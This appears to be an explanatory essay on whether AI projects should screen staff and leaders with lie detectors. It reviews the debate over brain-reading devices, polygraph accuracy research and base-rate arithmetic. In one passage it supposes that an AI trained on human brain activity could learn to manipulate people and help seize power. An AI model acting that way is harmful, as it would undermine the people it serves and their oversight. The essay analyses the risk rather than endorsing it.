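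Other supporters care less about courts and want many people to own detectors, including employers, job applicants, business partners, and small groups guarding against people who join under false pretences. They think people waste a huge amount of effort on deceiving others and guarding against deception, and that groups that stopped doing so would quickly outcompete the rest of society. The founders of an AI company, for example, might test each other before they start work and every year after that, without handing the device to a government. These supporters blame the bad reputation of lie detectors on the polygraph, which is about a century old, and suspect that a serious research effort could do far better.

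One proposal would use brain scans to screen people who work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. Researchers in the scanner would be asked what respecting democratic values means to them, whether they would still respect those values if AGI gave them great power, and whether they are spies. Supporters hope the scan would be over 99% accurate, but that figure rests on a claim by No Lie MRI, a company that sells the method. They argue that even a less accurate scan could show whom to investigate more closely, which is also how careful defenders of the polygraph use that test.

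These questions require different kinds of answers. A researcher who is asked "Are you a spy?" knows the answer. One who is asked what democratic values mean has to give a definition, and could sincerely give one that would alarm everybody else. One who is asked about having great power has to predict their own behavior, and may honestly expect to behave well and be wrong.

The most ambitious version would make passing a lie-detection test a condition of holding power. Nobody could become a head of government, or presumably the head of an AI project, without showing that they had good intentions, meant to keep their promises and had no ulterior motives that the public ought to know about. Supporters think this would solve one of civilisation's biggest problems. It would also solve the problem of Elithrion's emperor if the emperor agreed to take the test.

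This debate became more concrete in 2026 because of Conduit, a start-up trying to turn thoughts into text by recording brain activity from outside the skull. Naomi Bashkansky joined it in July after working on alignment and safety at OpenAI, according to Ynetnews' *Chess prodigy leaves OpenAI to build startup turning thoughts directly into text*. In *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Bashkansky (2026) imagines a headband that would let people direct AI systems with half-formed thoughts, making AI an extension of its user instead of a replacement. She presents "telepathy" as a way to work with AI, and the future she describes doesn't include lie detection.

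The link between the project and honesty came mainly from other people. Keller, in *Don't Build Mindreading*, describes the promise as trust through "verified honesty", which could help ensure prosperity and peace. Keller opposes the technology, but some supporters do make this case. A reply to an essay by Decker, another opponent, argues that working telepathy would imply reliable lie detection, and that lie detection is good. With consent or a warrant, it could free people imprisoned for crimes they didn't commit. It could also remove the large costs people bear because they can't trust those they deal with. The reply predicts that the honest and the powerless would gain most.

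Supporters disagree about what would prevent abuse. The reply to Decker relies on the US Constitution's Fourth and Fifth Amendments, which restrict searches and compelled testimony, to protect Americans in many situations from being forced to take a test. Harris sees the Fifth Amendment as an obstacle that technology has already weakened. The Supreme Court lets the authorities compel defendants to give blood and saliva, and he regards the ban on compelled testimony as a relic of a time when people thought lying under oath would damn their souls. If Harris is right about the law, one of the main safeguards in the reply is gone.

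### Leave it unbuilt

Keller begins with people who needed to lie. Oskar Schindler saved more than 1,000 Jews during the Holocaust by deceiving Nazi officials, bribing them and spending his whole fortune. The authorities investigated and caught some of the people he was bribing. If they had been able to detect lies, Schindler and his workers would have died. Keller adds two groups who depended on their superiors not knowing what they thought: officials who pretended not to recognise forged papers when grandmothers were fleeing Yugoslavia, and Polish and Egyptian soldiers who were unwilling to fire on protesters.

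Keller accepts that people can misuse any technology, and that this is no argument against trains or washing machines, but objects to mind-reading because its benefits are lopsided. Everyone who can get a headband gains about equally from working faster. But friends who enjoy a project together gain very little from detecting a traitor. A large corporation gains more, because it can find out who is thinking of leaving. A criminal who fears that his subordinates will testify against him gains a great deal, and a dictator gains most of all.

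A dictatorship can deal with only so many rebels at once. People who hate the government stay quiet until they believe enough others will rise up with them, and then they may all rebel together. A ruler who can read minds can find the doubters one at a time, before they find each other. Keller imagines generals, company founders and politicians in China around 2030 who put on their headbands for work and take a short quiz on Xi Jinping Thought, which is as boring as any other compulsory training. In this scenario, anyone who shows too much sympathy for a foreign country is reported to counterintelligence, and anyone who shows too much dislike of the leader faces re-education or worse.

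Decker thinks a ruler wouldn't need to test the public. Authoritarian states can already suppress crowds, and protests bring down a government only when its security forces refuse to shoot. But rulers find it hard to monitor the people who could replace them. They now divide power among rival bodies and have everyone watch everyone else. With a good detector, they could instead select people who were perfectly loyal.

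Decker asks whether we want an American president to be able to scan officials for personal loyalty above the Constitution, or to find out who would support a coup. The government already uses polygraphs to screen people who handle secrets. In Decker's view, the polygraph's unreliability, which the security official complains about, is the best thing about it, because "we have been saved due to them not working".

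This argument applies to AI projects as well as armies. The chief executive in the earlier example had to worry that any engineer she approached might report her. With an accurate detector, she could ask every engineer, "Would you go to the regulator if I told you to do something illegal?" and keep only those who truthfully answered no. A project that adopted the second response could therefore destroy the whistleblowing that the first response depends on.

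Decker also worries about ordinary people in free countries. According to Decker, British police question 12,000 people a year over online messages that might cause annoyance or anxiety. Decker doubts that such a society would restrain itself if it could also see people's unwanted sexual or violent thoughts. Other opponents would therefore ban even a simple lie detector, whether or not the person tested consents. If you can't lie, and everyone takes your silence for an admission, you can't keep a secret. Consent then means little, because anyone who refused would struggle to find a job or keep a relationship.

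Keller doesn't believe that a responsible company could develop the technology and keep it away from tyrants. Employees learn how to build a device and take the knowledge elsewhere, while datasets and suppliers make the next company's work easier. Keller's example is IBM, which sold police software in China that the authorities used to persecute people in Xinjiang. IBM later cut its ties and tried to stop the software from spreading, but people still knew how to build it. The pace of progress isn't fixed, though, so people can still delay the technology by refusing to work on it. Keller asks them not to build or fund the datasets or hardware, and not to sell recordings of their own brains.

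Neither writer thinks AI safety justifies the risk. Keller accepts that mind-reading would benefit research on making AI behave as intended, but isn't convinced the benefits are large. For a while, chess teams of humans and computers could beat computers alone, but that advantage has since declined. Decker sees little benefit in sending instructions to a laptop faster, since people can already type or speak to it, and AI agents increasingly work for long periods without instructions.

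### Lie detection without mind-reading

Some people who have followed the argument over Conduit take a middle position. They think lie detection is probably good, though they are very unsure, and general mind-reading is probably bad. They reason that mind-reading has much the same benefits and drawbacks as lie detection, but also makes people easier to manipulate. An AI system trained on human brain activity might learn to influence people more effectively, which would help an AI or a person trying to seize power.

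On this view, society could support research on detecting whether someone is telling the truth and discourage research on reading what they are thinking. This division would be more practical if lie detection is much easier than mind reading, as Harris expects. A device like Conduit's might also be able to read only words that the wearer is deliberately trying to send, in which case it would not expose liars.

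Keller rejects the division and calls anything that looks at thoughts or feelings "a tool for tyrants". There is good reason to doubt the division, because Decker's loyalty test does not require a device that reads thoughts. A general can answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether he would support a coup, and a reliable lie detector would show whether he was lying. A defender of the middle position would therefore have to restrict the questions as well as the devices. That is possible in principle, just as police can measure how much alcohol a driver has drunk without asking about the driver's politics.

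### Where the views part

Harris and other supporters become more enthusiastic as a detector gets more accurate, while Keller and Decker become more alarmed. But the two sides may have different levels of accuracy in mind. A ruler might be content to dismiss ten loyal officers along with one disloyal one, while an AI project that did the same to its engineers would soon have trouble hiring. The reply to Decker suggests that dictators have little use for a lie detector because they already have methods of coercion that don't depend on the truth.

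Base rates complicate Harris's comparison with criminal courts. There is already some evidence against a defendant, but not against most of the people an AI project would screen. A test accurate enough to improve trials could therefore lead a security office to suspect very many innocent people. This concerns those who prefer logs and reviewers.

Much also depends on whether newer methods can do what the polygraph can't. Even Harris doubts that fMRI will lead to a practical mind-reader. Decker suspects that Conduit's product will fail, but expects the technology to improve as long as people pay for it. If nobody can build a good detector, an AI project will have to rely on other safeguards, and the campaign against detectors will be less urgent.

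Keller and Decker, like the people they oppose, assume that a device could reveal someone's loyalties or plans. Elithrion's warning about people who rehearse false goals for decades casts doubt on this assumption. A detector that failed for this reason would miss an aspiring emperor at an AI project, and it might also miss a general who had trained himself to feel fond of the dictator.

If a detector could reveal people's goals, the remaining disagreement would be about who controlled it. Those who want to test people before giving them power imagine the public or a board asking the questions. Their critics expect leaders to refuse the test, saying they know state or company secrets, or to insist on a device that their own staff have adjusted. They also expect these leaders to gradually make tests compulsory for soldiers, civil servants and researchers at AI companies.

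## How accurate polygraph tests are

Even defenders of the comparison question test accept that no bodily reaction is unique to lying. The psychologist David Raskin, a leading defender, wrote this in 1986. An examiner can therefore reach the wrong conclusion even when the equipment works perfectly.

### Why an honest person can fail

On a polygraph chart, an innocent person's fear of not being believed can look just like a thief's fear of getting caught. Suppose an engineer is wrongly suspected of copying a model's weights. Defenders of the test expect the comparison questions to trouble her more than the questions about the weights, since she is certain that she didn't take them. But the psychologist Gershon Ben-Shakhar argues in *A Critical Review of the Control Questions Test (CQT)* that a person can be certain of the truth and still be afraid that nobody will believe it. The engineer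 knows that only the questions about the weights put her job at risk.

Examiners used to call the comparison questions "control questions". In science, a control matches the thing under test in every respect except one. By that standard, an innocent engineer shouldn't be able to tell which questions are about the crime. But anyone can tell, because those questions mention the missing weights, while the others are vague and concern events from years ago. Ben-Shakhar thinks the newer name doesn't fix this.

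If the theory behind the test is right, an unusually scrupulous engineer is more likely to fail than one who has often lied and stolen. The scrupulous engineer has very little to worry about when she hears the comparison questions, so she will react to them weakly.

The examiner's opinion of the suspect is another source of error, because the signals a polygraph records are sensitive to small changes in the examiner's voice. Two defenders of the test, Honts and Perry, warned in 1992 that an unethical examiner could make a suspect fail by dwelling on the relevant questions. Ben-Shakhar adds that an honest examiner could do the same without noticing.

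In 1986, the American television programme *60 Minutes* showed that an examiner's expectations can influence the result of a polygraph test. Its producers asked three examiners, separately, to find out which of four employees had stolen some photographic equipment, although nothing had been stolen. The producers told each examiner that a particular employee was under suspicion, but named a different one each time. All three examiners confidently identified the person they had been told about. If each had picked an employee at random, the chance of this happening would have been one in 64.

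Three examiners on television are a small sample, and the formal evidence on whether expectations influence examiners is mixed. In a 1994 experiment, examiners' expectations changed how they scored ambiguous charts but not clear ones. *Believing Is Seeing*, an article on polygraph scoring, cites a 2009 study that also found an effect. But a 1998 experiment that set examiners' expectations before 28 complete examinations found none.

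### Staged crimes and real ones

To find out how often examiners are wrong, researchers have to know who was lying. They usually set up a *mock crime*, in which some volunteers commit an offence, others do not, and an examiner tests them all. Heo and Hwang sent volunteers to clean an office. Those playing the thief found a ring in a desk drawer, pocketed it when nobody was looking and later denied taking it during the polygraph test. All volunteers, guilty or innocent, earned the most if they came across as truthful.

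In *Using Polygraph to Detect Passengers Carrying Illegal Items* (2019), Yu, Wu and colleagues had students pack a suitcase, some of them with fake drugs or a fake bomb. An experimenter who didn't know what was inside then questioned them. In two experiments, with 78 and 164 students, the researchers' analysis correctly classified between 82% and 95% of each group. This wasn't quite the standard test, because the comparison questions were about personal details and ordinary luggage instead of old misdeeds.

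Mock-crime experiments give researchers a lot of control. Honts and Reavy (2015), in *The Comparison Question Polygraph Test*, randomly assigned 250 paid participants to be guilty or innocent, and the examiner who scored the charts didn't know which were which. But participants who commit a mock theft haven't really done anything wrong, and innocent participants don't risk their careers if they fail. These experiments are therefore a poor way to measure how often honest people panic when accused, which may be the main danger of polygraph tests.

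Field studies use polygraph charts from real investigations, usually by the police, and compare them with what investigators later established. The people tested are really afraid, but it is harder to determine whether they lied.

Ben-Shakhar wants a study that combines the advantages of laboratory and field studies: a real transgression, anxious examinees, certain knowledge of who did it, and a representative set of cases. He and three colleagues came close to running one in 1982, but most of the guilty participants either refused the test or confessed just before it, which left only two guilty people to examine. The experiment illustrates how the polygraph can frighten people, but it isn't useful for estimating the test's accuracy.

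### What the 2003 review found

The National Research Council found 194 studies for its 2003 review, but only 57 met its minimum standards and reported enough data to estimate accuracy. The standards were not very demanding. For example, the truth had to be established independently of the test, and the people scoring the charts couldn't know it. Of the 57 studies, the council gave just 18% a good mark for scientific rigour and 9% for relevance to real polygraph testing. Few were of the quality that America's main science funding agencies usually require.

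The review summarised each study with an *accuracy index*, the area under the curve of sensitivity against false positive rate. The index is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive person's chart looks more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person's. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.0.

The laboratory studies covered 3,099 examinations in 52 datasets, and the datasets had a median accuracy index of 0.86. The middle half of the datasets fell between 0.81 and 0.91. For comparison question tests alone, the median was 0.85. The seven field datasets, which covered 582 examinations, had a median of 0.89 but ranged from 0.71 to nearly 1.0.

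If the scores of truthful and deceptive people follow bell curves of equal width, an examiner using a test with an index of 0.86 will catch about 60% of deceptive people while wrongly flagging 10% of truthful ones. To catch 75%, the examiner would have to flag about 20% of truthful people. The index is therefore different from the percentage of people the test classifies correctly. The invented test in the earlier example of the spy among 100 staff, with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%, would have an index of about 0.93, which is higher than in at least three-quarters of the datasets in the review.

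Accuracy also varied widely around the medians. In studies where examiners wrongly flagged roughly 10% of truthful people, sensitivity ranged from 43% to 100%. Some of this variation is chance, since the typical laboratory study tested only 48 people, but the reviewers concluded that chance could not explain all of it. They looked for other causes, such as study quality and funding source, with little success. The test had also not improved over the decades. An AI company that hired an examiner would have little idea where between 43% and 100% the sensitivity of its tests would fall.

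The National Research Council thought that accuracy in practice was probably lower than these figures, even in specific-incident tests. It compared the polygraph with medical tests, which seldom do as well in everyday use as in their first trials. Developers try out a new test on clear-cut cases, with expert staff and well-maintained equipment. Ordinary clinics and polygraph examiners don't have these advantages. The council said it could not estimate the size of the difference from the available evidence.

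The reviewers were also uneasy about who had produced the evidence. Most of the research money came from agencies that rely on the polygraph, and the institute that led the US government's polygraph research also trained the government's examiners. The reviewers had heard "numerous disturbing allegations", mostly from the early 1990s, that agencies had suppressed findings and removed researchers, but they did not investigate them. A rough comparison found little difference between the results of studies with different sources of funding.

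### Later surveys by supporters

The American Polygraph Association, the largest professional body of examiners, decided that from 2012 its members should use only methods backed by published evidence. A committee surveyed the research to find out which qualified. *Meta-Analytic Survey of Criterion Accuracy of Validated Polygraph Techniques*, the 2011 report by Gougler, Nelson and colleagues, covered 38 studies and 3,723 examinations. About 13% of results were inconclusive, and 87% of the remaining decisions were correct. The figure was 89% for tests about a single incident and 85% for tests that covered several separate issues.

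These figures leave out two techniques whose supporters reported accuracy above 99%. The committee had good reason to doubt those results, because the people who owned the techniques had also run the studies and scored charts in them. In a small study of one technique, the researchers removed a truthful participant who had falsely confessed, then reported perfect accuracy. For the other technique, the committee at first received only the cases that the scorers had got right.

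Polygraph supporters have made more modest claims about accuracy in their reviews over time. Stan Abrams, one such supporter, put it at 98% in 1973, 91% in 1977 and 88% in 1989. Gougler and colleagues call the polygraph "highly accurate" but say that the evidence doesn't support claims of near-perfection. They found that every technique they examined could detect deceptive people better than chance, but they could not say that every technique could also clear truthful people better than chance. The ability to clear truthful people matters a great deal to an employer whose staff are mostly honest.

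*A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test* (Honts, Thurber and Handler, 2021) is the largest survey. It combines 138 datasets containing 11,053 decisions, and 43% of the datasets appeared too late for the 2003 review. Its pooled sensitivity is 88% and its pooled false positive rate is about 16%, but it warns against relying on either figure because the studies set their thresholds in different ways. It also looks closely at 11 studies from the middle of the range. Examiners in those studies were right in 86% of the cases they decided, and they reached no decision for 18% of innocent people and 10% of guilty ones.

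Handler worked for a company that sells lie detection technology and also sat on the American Polygraph Association's committee, so the two surveys are not fully independent. But the surveys' figures are not greatly different from those of the sceptical 2003 review. The two sides disagree mainly about whether such figures apply outside the studies.

Honts and colleagues doubt that every agency achieves these accuracy rates. They discuss a 2016 criminal case in which an FBI supervisor testified that the bureau tries hard to avoid missing guilty people, has almost no concern about flagging innocent ones, and treats an inconclusive result as a sign of deception. Honts had calculated from government data that only 17% of innocent people would escape interrogation under this policy, while the other 83% would face questioning that might lead to a false confession. Evidently, a test that does well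 in a survey can still wrongly flag many innocent people if an agency chooses a harsh enough rule.

### The confession problem

Most field studies use confessions to establish who was guilty, but the polygraph test itself helps determine who confesses. Ryan, who headed research at the US Defense Department's polygraph institute, set out the critics' argument. A guilty person who fails the test is interrogated and may confess, while one who passes goes home, and the mistake will probably never come to light.

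The National Research Council illustrates the effect with an invented city where examiners test 300 guilty suspects. Two-thirds fail. Police press harder on those who fail, so 30% of them confess, compared with 10% of those who pass. A researcher then studies the confirmed cases:

| | Failed the test | Passed the test | Apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All guilty suspects | 200 | 100 | 67% |
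| Guilty suspects who confessed | 60 | 10 | 86% |

The researcher's arithmetic is correct, but the sample is missing 90 of the 100 guilty people who beat the test (90%) and 140 of the 200 who failed it (70%). With the same confession rates, a true sensitivity of 80% would appear to be 92%.

The distortion would be worse if police interrogated only the people who failed. Every confessed criminal in the sample would then have failed, so sensitivity would appear to be 100% even if the examiner had decided each result by tossing a coin. The psychologist William Iacono published a similar argument in 1991, showing that a study based on confessions could in principle report nearly perfect accuracy for a worthless test.

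Mistakes about innocent people can also go uncounted. If an innocent engineer fails the test, investigators may focus on her and stop looking for the real thief. A study that includes only cases with a confession will then miss the error unless someone else later admits to the theft. Even so, Ben-Shakhar points to two field studies from the 1970s in which examiners did no better than chance with innocent suspects.

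At an AI project, spies who passed the test would be the equivalent of the missing criminals. The security office would record them as honest, so its files would make the test look more accurate than it was.

### How the proponents reply

Supporters of the polygraph, including the American Polygraph Association's committee, acknowledge that relying on confessions can inflate accuracy estimates. In its report, the committee notes that the one study in its survey that used only confessions reported near-perfect results. But Honts and colleagues object that Iacono's coin-toss case is a thought experiment that critics treat as evidence.

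They have a fair point, because mock-crime experiments don't rely on confessions and still find accuracy well above chance. A test that worked on students probably wouldn't become useless on real suspects. But the confession problem can matter without being extreme. In the invented city, it makes a test that misses a third of guilty people appear to miss only a seventh.

Some field studies estimate accuracy without relying on confessions. In *paired testing*, examiners test two people whose accounts contradict each other, so one of them must be lying. If the examiner has an 85% chance of being right about each person, and the two results are independent, one person will fail and the other will pass in 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5%, of pairs. Coin tosses would produce this result in only 50% of pairs. Researchers can therefore estimate accuracy from the share of pairs with one pass and one fail.

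Honts and colleagues found two studies that used paired testing. They measured accuracy with a correlation between test results and the truth, where 1 means every result is right and 0 means the results are unrelated to the truth. The paired studies scored 0.72 and 0.80, compared with an average of 0.71 for field studies. If confessions had greatly inflated the scores of the other field studies, the paired studies should have scored lower.

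This is the proponents' best evidence, but it comes from just two studies, and critics dispute the method. The calculation above works only if the two results are independent, and an examiner who has just failed one person has a reason to expect the other to pass. Honts and colleagues do not claim that paired testing solves the problem, and they call the sameness of methods in the field research "clearly a weakness".

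Honts and colleagues' evidence on stakes is less convincing. Critics say that laboratory results are a poor guide to how the test performs on frightened people, while many examiners believe that fear makes it work better. The National Research Council considered both ideas plausible, since high stakes could strengthen the reactions of both liars and innocent people. Honts and colleagues found that accuracy rose with motivation. On their scale, it was 0.61 in experiments that offered volunteers no reward for a good result, 0.65 in experiments that offered one, and 0.76 in real cases.

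However, the real cases come from field studies, most of which depend on confessions. The higher score could be due to real fear or to the liars missing from those studies, and these data can't separate the two. When Honts and colleagues analysed the experiments alone, the difference between volunteers with and without a reward was small enough to be due to chance.

Wrongful convictions offer a different check, because exoneration doesn't depend on the polygraph. Honts and colleagues cite a 2013 study of wrongly convicted people who had taken polygraph tests before their convictions. About 63% of those tests had supported the person's innocence. That figure is probably too low, because people who pass a test are presumably less likely to end up in prison, and so less likely to be in the sample. Confession studies have the opposite bias, in the polygraph's favour.

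Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019) make the main recent statement of the critics' case in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique*. They reviewed the research published since 2003 and concluded that its quality had changed little. They accept that the test does better than chance but say its error rate is unknown. They also accuse supporters of misrepresenting the 2003 review as proof of high accuracy. Honts and colleagues reply that most of these arguments are unsupported speculation.

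Relations between the camps have been poor for decades. In CREST's seminar transcript *The Polygraph*, a speaker recalls a conference where a German researcher on Honts's side shook Ben-Shakhar's hand and told him, "I disagree with every single word you said," and Ben-Shakhar laughed.

Iacono and Ben-Shakhar seem right that nobody knows the error rate of polygraph tests in real investigations. The rate isn't necessarily terrible, though, and a company investigating a known leak could still learn something from a test. It should treat the supporters' accuracy figures of 85% to 90% as an upper limit. *Lie Detection*, a review in the journal *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, takes a similar position. It finds that physiological methods detect lies better than people do by watching behaviour, but remain well below the standard of "beyond a reasonable doubt".

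Experiments also show that training can lower the test's accuracy, though nobody knows how often this happens in practice.

### Screening

Nearly all of these figures come from tests about a specific incident. Honts and colleagues deliberately left out studies of broad pre-employment screening, so an AI project can't use their survey to judge how well a polygraph would pick out a disloyal employee when no incident is known to have happened.

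A few researchers have simulated screening by having volunteers commit a staged offence and then asking them about several topics. The most favourable simulation that met the National Research Council's minimum standards tried out the directed-lie test that the Energy Department later used. The researchers reported a sensitivity of about 85% and a false positive rate of about 22%. But they had told guilty volunteers to confess as soon as the examiner confronted them, so if a volunteer did not confess, the examiner knew that the result was probably a mistake. The examiner could then look for another explanation of the reactions. If there was one, the researchers could drop that person from the study, which removed false positives and made the test look more accurate.

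Polygraph tests were less accurate in other simulations. In one 1989 experiment, examiners missed 66% of the guilty volunteers. Two small studies of job-applicant screening produced results in the bottom quarter of all those the reviewers examined.

Only one study measured accuracy in a real screening programme. It covered 769 tests of people who applied for security jobs at Atlanta's airport between 1995 and 1997. Examiners asked about convictions, bankruptcies and recent marijuana use. The accuracy index was a respectable 0.81, but the study fell short of the review's minimum standards. The examiners used an older type of test without comparison questions and judged the charts by overall impression. The questions were also less ambiguous than most screening questions about secrets, because applicants know whether they have ever been bankrupt.

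The reviewers thought polygraph tests were almost certainly less accurate in screening than in investigations of specific incidents, partly because the broad questions used in screening are ambiguous. These questions also resemble comparison questions, since both ask about vague past conduct, so a person's reactions to the two are likely to differ less. In the simulations, by contrast, everyone knew there was a specific offence to find, and the guilty knew exactly what they had done. The studies also tested a far higher proportion of guilty people than a normal workforce contains, and a flag is much less reliable when few people are guilty.

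Several screening studies also found that even when examiners could tell that someone was lying, they often couldn't tell which question the person was lying about. Suppose that an engineer is passing a model's weights to a foreign government, but reacts most strongly to a question about drugs. The examiner asks about drugs, the engineer admits to smoking marijuana at university, and the examiner clears her, even though the test had correctly flagged her as deceptive. The reviewers recommended training examiners to treat a strong reaction as a possible sign of deception on any of the questions.

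There is little evidence on whether the test works equally well on people from different backgrounds, which matters to AI projects because so many AI researchers come from abroad. In one set of 1,141 examinations from government training classes, truthful African Americans failed significantly more often than truthful white people. A later set of 375 showed no reliable difference. The reviewers found only one study on ethnicity, which compared Bedouin groups in Israel, and it was reported too poorly to interpret. There is slightly better evidence on psychopaths, whom people often expect to beat the test. Two studies of prisoners found that psychopaths' lies were no harder to detect than other inmates' lies.

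In 2003 reviewers for the National Research Council could not find a single field experiment on polygraph accuracy, but the council suggested ways to study screening better. One was to train actors to be either deceptive or truthful and present them to unsuspecting examiners as applicants for sensitive jobs. Another was to mix old charts of spies caught by other means with charts from randomly chosen colleagues and see whether examiners could pick out the spies. An AI project considering screening its staff could run the study with actors itself, and it would learn more about its own examiners than it could from any published survey.

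## What test errors mean when few of those tested are disloyal

An AI project that knows its polygraph test's error rates still has to decide what a failed test means. That depends mostly on what share of the people it tests are disloyal.

The *positive predictive value* (PPV) is the chance that a person flagged by a test is deceptive. It depends on the base rate (*b*), the sensitivity (*s*) and the false positive rate (*f*).

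If *N* people take the test, *N* × *b* of them are deceptive, and the test flags *N* × *b* × *s* of those. The other *N* × (1 − *b*) are truthful, and the test flags *N* × (1 − *b*) × *f* of them. Dividing the deceptive people flagged by everyone flagged makes *N* cancel out:

PPV = (*s* × *b*) / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

This is a form of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. If *s* and *f* are equal, the test is useless and the formula returns the base rate.

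To keep the arithmetic simple, the examples below assume that every test ends in a fail or a pass, that *s* and *f* are the same for everyone in the group, and that nobody uses countermeasures. They also assume that people understand the questions and know the true answers. Real polygraph testing breaks all of these assumptions, usually in ways that make the results worse.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

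The National Research Council compared two imaginary groups of 10,000 people taking the same test, which has an accuracy index of 0.90. One group is made up of national laboratory employees, ten of whom are spies, and the other of criminal suspects, half of whom are guilty. A strict threshold flags 80% of deceptive people, and a lenient one flags 20%.

| | Employees, strict | Employees, lenient | Suspects, strict | Suspects, lenient |
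|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty people flagged | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 4,000 of 5,000 | 1,000 of 5,000 |
| Innocent people flagged | 1,598 of 9,990 | 39 of 9,990 | 800 of 5,000 | 19 of 5,000 |
| Everyone flagged | 1,606 | 41 | 4,800 | 1,019 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.5% | 5% | 83% | 98% |

Under the strict threshold, five in six suspects who fail the test are guilty, but only about one in 200 laboratory employees who fail is a spy. The test is equally accurate in both groups. The results differ because the laboratories have so many honest employees that the 16% who fail far outnumber the 80% of spies who fail.

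With the lenient threshold, nearly all the honest employees pass, but so do eight of the ten spies. The test then classifies 99.5% of the employees correctly, while an examiner who declared everybody honest without testing anyone would be correct for 99.9%. A threshold in between, which catches five of the ten spies, flags 340 innocent people.

An employer learns very little from a pass. Under the lenient threshold, passing lowers the chance that an employee is a spy from 0.1% to 0.08%. An agency that treats a pass as clearance is relying almost entirely on spies being rare.

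The National Research Council also calculated how many innocent people a test flags for each deceptive person it catches. With the same error rates, this number is about 1,000 times higher when one person in 1,000 is deceptive than when half are. Improving the test makes much less difference. If one employee in 1,000 is a spy and the test catches 80% of spies, raising the accuracy index from 0.80 to 0.90 only reduces the number of innocent people flagged per spy caught from about 450 to about 200.

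All these figures make the polygraph look better than it is, because they assume an index of 0.90, which the council thought was higher than anyone could expect in the field. The calculations also assume that the scores of truthful and deceptive people follow bell curves of equal width. The council warned readers not to take the numbers as exact, but thought that other credible assumptions would not change their order of magnitude.

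The same arithmetic applies to any lie detector with similar accuracy. *The politics of deceptive borders* (2019), which examines iBorderCtrl, a lie detection system for borders, repeats the council's objection to screening whole populations.

Nobody knows what share of a real workforce is disloyal. The National Research Council noted that the FBI had had one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history. It thought the share of major threats in American security agencies was almost certainly far below 1%, even if there were ten times as many as the press had reported.

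The base rate also depends on what counts as guilt. Among the first 2,000 people in the Energy Department's screening programme, 85 showed significant reactions. All 85 eventually admitted to a minor security lapse, and the department cleared them. Some of the programme's representatives took these admissions as evidence that the test was highly accurate.

But people repeatedly told the National Research Council that almost everyone with a security clearance has committed a minor lapse. If the department was looking for minor lapses, the base rate was close to 100%, and the test probably missed most of the other 1,915 people. If it was looking for spies, all 85 flags were false positives, unless someone had confessed to a minor lapse to hide spying. The department's examiners seemed to count minor lapses when someone failed the test but only spying when someone passed, which made the test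 look right in both cases.

### A project with 1,000 staff

Suppose an AI project has 1,000 staff, two of whom secretly serve another state. It tests everyone, and the test flags 80% of disloyal staff and 16% of loyal staff, as under the council's strict threshold.

On average, the test flags 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 disloyal people and 0.16 × 998 ≈ 160 honest ones. The positive predictive value is

1.6 / (1.6 + 159.7) ≈ 1%

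The security office now has a list of about 161 people who failed the test, and each has about a 1% chance of being disloyal. There is also a 36% chance that at least one of the two disloyal people passed. Being on the list also harms the honest people named.

For half of those flagged to be disloyal, the test would have to flag equal numbers of honest and disloyal people. The false positive rate *f* would then have to satisfy *f* × 998 = 1.6, which makes it about 0.16%, a hundredth of the assumed rate. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the test would need an accuracy index of about 0.996 to achieve that rate and still catch 80% of disloyal staff.

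The laboratory studies in the 2003 review had a median index of 0.86. At that level, a test that caught 80% of disloyal people would also flag about 25% of honest ones, so the project would have around 246 innocent people on its list instead of 160. The true number could be higher, since tests are probably less accurate in screening than in the laboratory.

The Energy Department tried mass screening in practice. In 1999, during an uproar over spying at the national laboratories, Energy Secretary Bill Richardson introduced polygraph tests at the department's headquarters and its three nuclear weapons laboratories, despite protests from scientific staff. Zelicoff writes in *Positive and Negative Predictive Values of Polygraphs* (2007) that examiners gave thousands of tests over the next six years and found no spies.

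That doesn't show that the tests failed, because there may have been no spies to find, but if there were any, the tests missed them. *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (Cumming, 2007) reports that on 30 October 2006 the department stopped using polygraphs to screen applicants and employees unless it had a specific cause.

### One leader

The same test gives a very different result when a project's board has serious doubts about one person, such as its chief executive. *The Need for Human Friendliness* gives a 20% chance of a hidden plan, which can serve as an example here, although Elithrion chose the inputs largely to fit a guess.

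If 200 of 1,000 leaders like this one have a hidden plan, the test flags 160 of those 200 and 128 of the 800 honest leaders. Of the 288 who fail, 160 have a plan, or about 56%. Of the 712 who pass, 40 have a plan, or about 6%.

So a failed test raises the board's estimate from 20% to 56%, whereas in the workforce it raised the estimate from 0.2% to only 1%. The evidence is equally strong in both cases, because a fail multiplies the *odds* of guilt, the ratio of guilty to innocent, by *s* / *f* = 0.80 / 0.16 = 5. The odds rise from 1:4 to 5:4 for the leader and from 1:499 to 5:499 for a member of staff. A pass multiplies the odds by (1 − *s*) / (1 − *f*), or about 0.24.

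| Probability of guilt before the test | After a fail | After a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (two disloyal people among 1,000) | 1% | 0.05% |
| 2% (one leaker among 50 suspects) | 9% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 21% | 1% |
| 20% (the leader) | 56% | 6% |
| 50% | 83% | 19% |

The base-rate objection is therefore strong against screening a workforce, but much weaker against testing a few people the project already has serious reason to doubt. The National Research Council similarly found that polygraph tests become drastically less attractive as the base rate falls below a few percent.

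The reason for doubt has to be real, though. A board that tests its chief executive only because chief executives are powerful has no specific reason to doubt this one, so the base rate stays the same even if the board calls the test an investigation. If 2% of such people have a hidden plan, one who fails is still about 91% likely to be honest.

Suspicion can also distort the test itself, as it seemed to do on *60 Minutes*. The National Research Council cited evidence that truthful people whom others believe to be guilty may react as liars are expected to. If the false positive rate for a suspected leader were 30% instead of 16%, failing the test would raise the probability of a plan to only 40%. The board would also count its suspicion twice, in the original 20% and in the chart.

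The sensitivity estimate could be wrong too. The accuracy estimates come from tests about particular past acts, and a plan for the future may produce weaker reactions. If the test caught only 40% of leaders with a hidden plan, a leader who passed would still have a 15% chance of having one, only slightly below the 20% chance before the test.

### Is 6% low enough?

A 6% risk is about one in 18. A company might accept that when hiring a cashier, but it is a very large risk if the person could use an AI system to take over a country.

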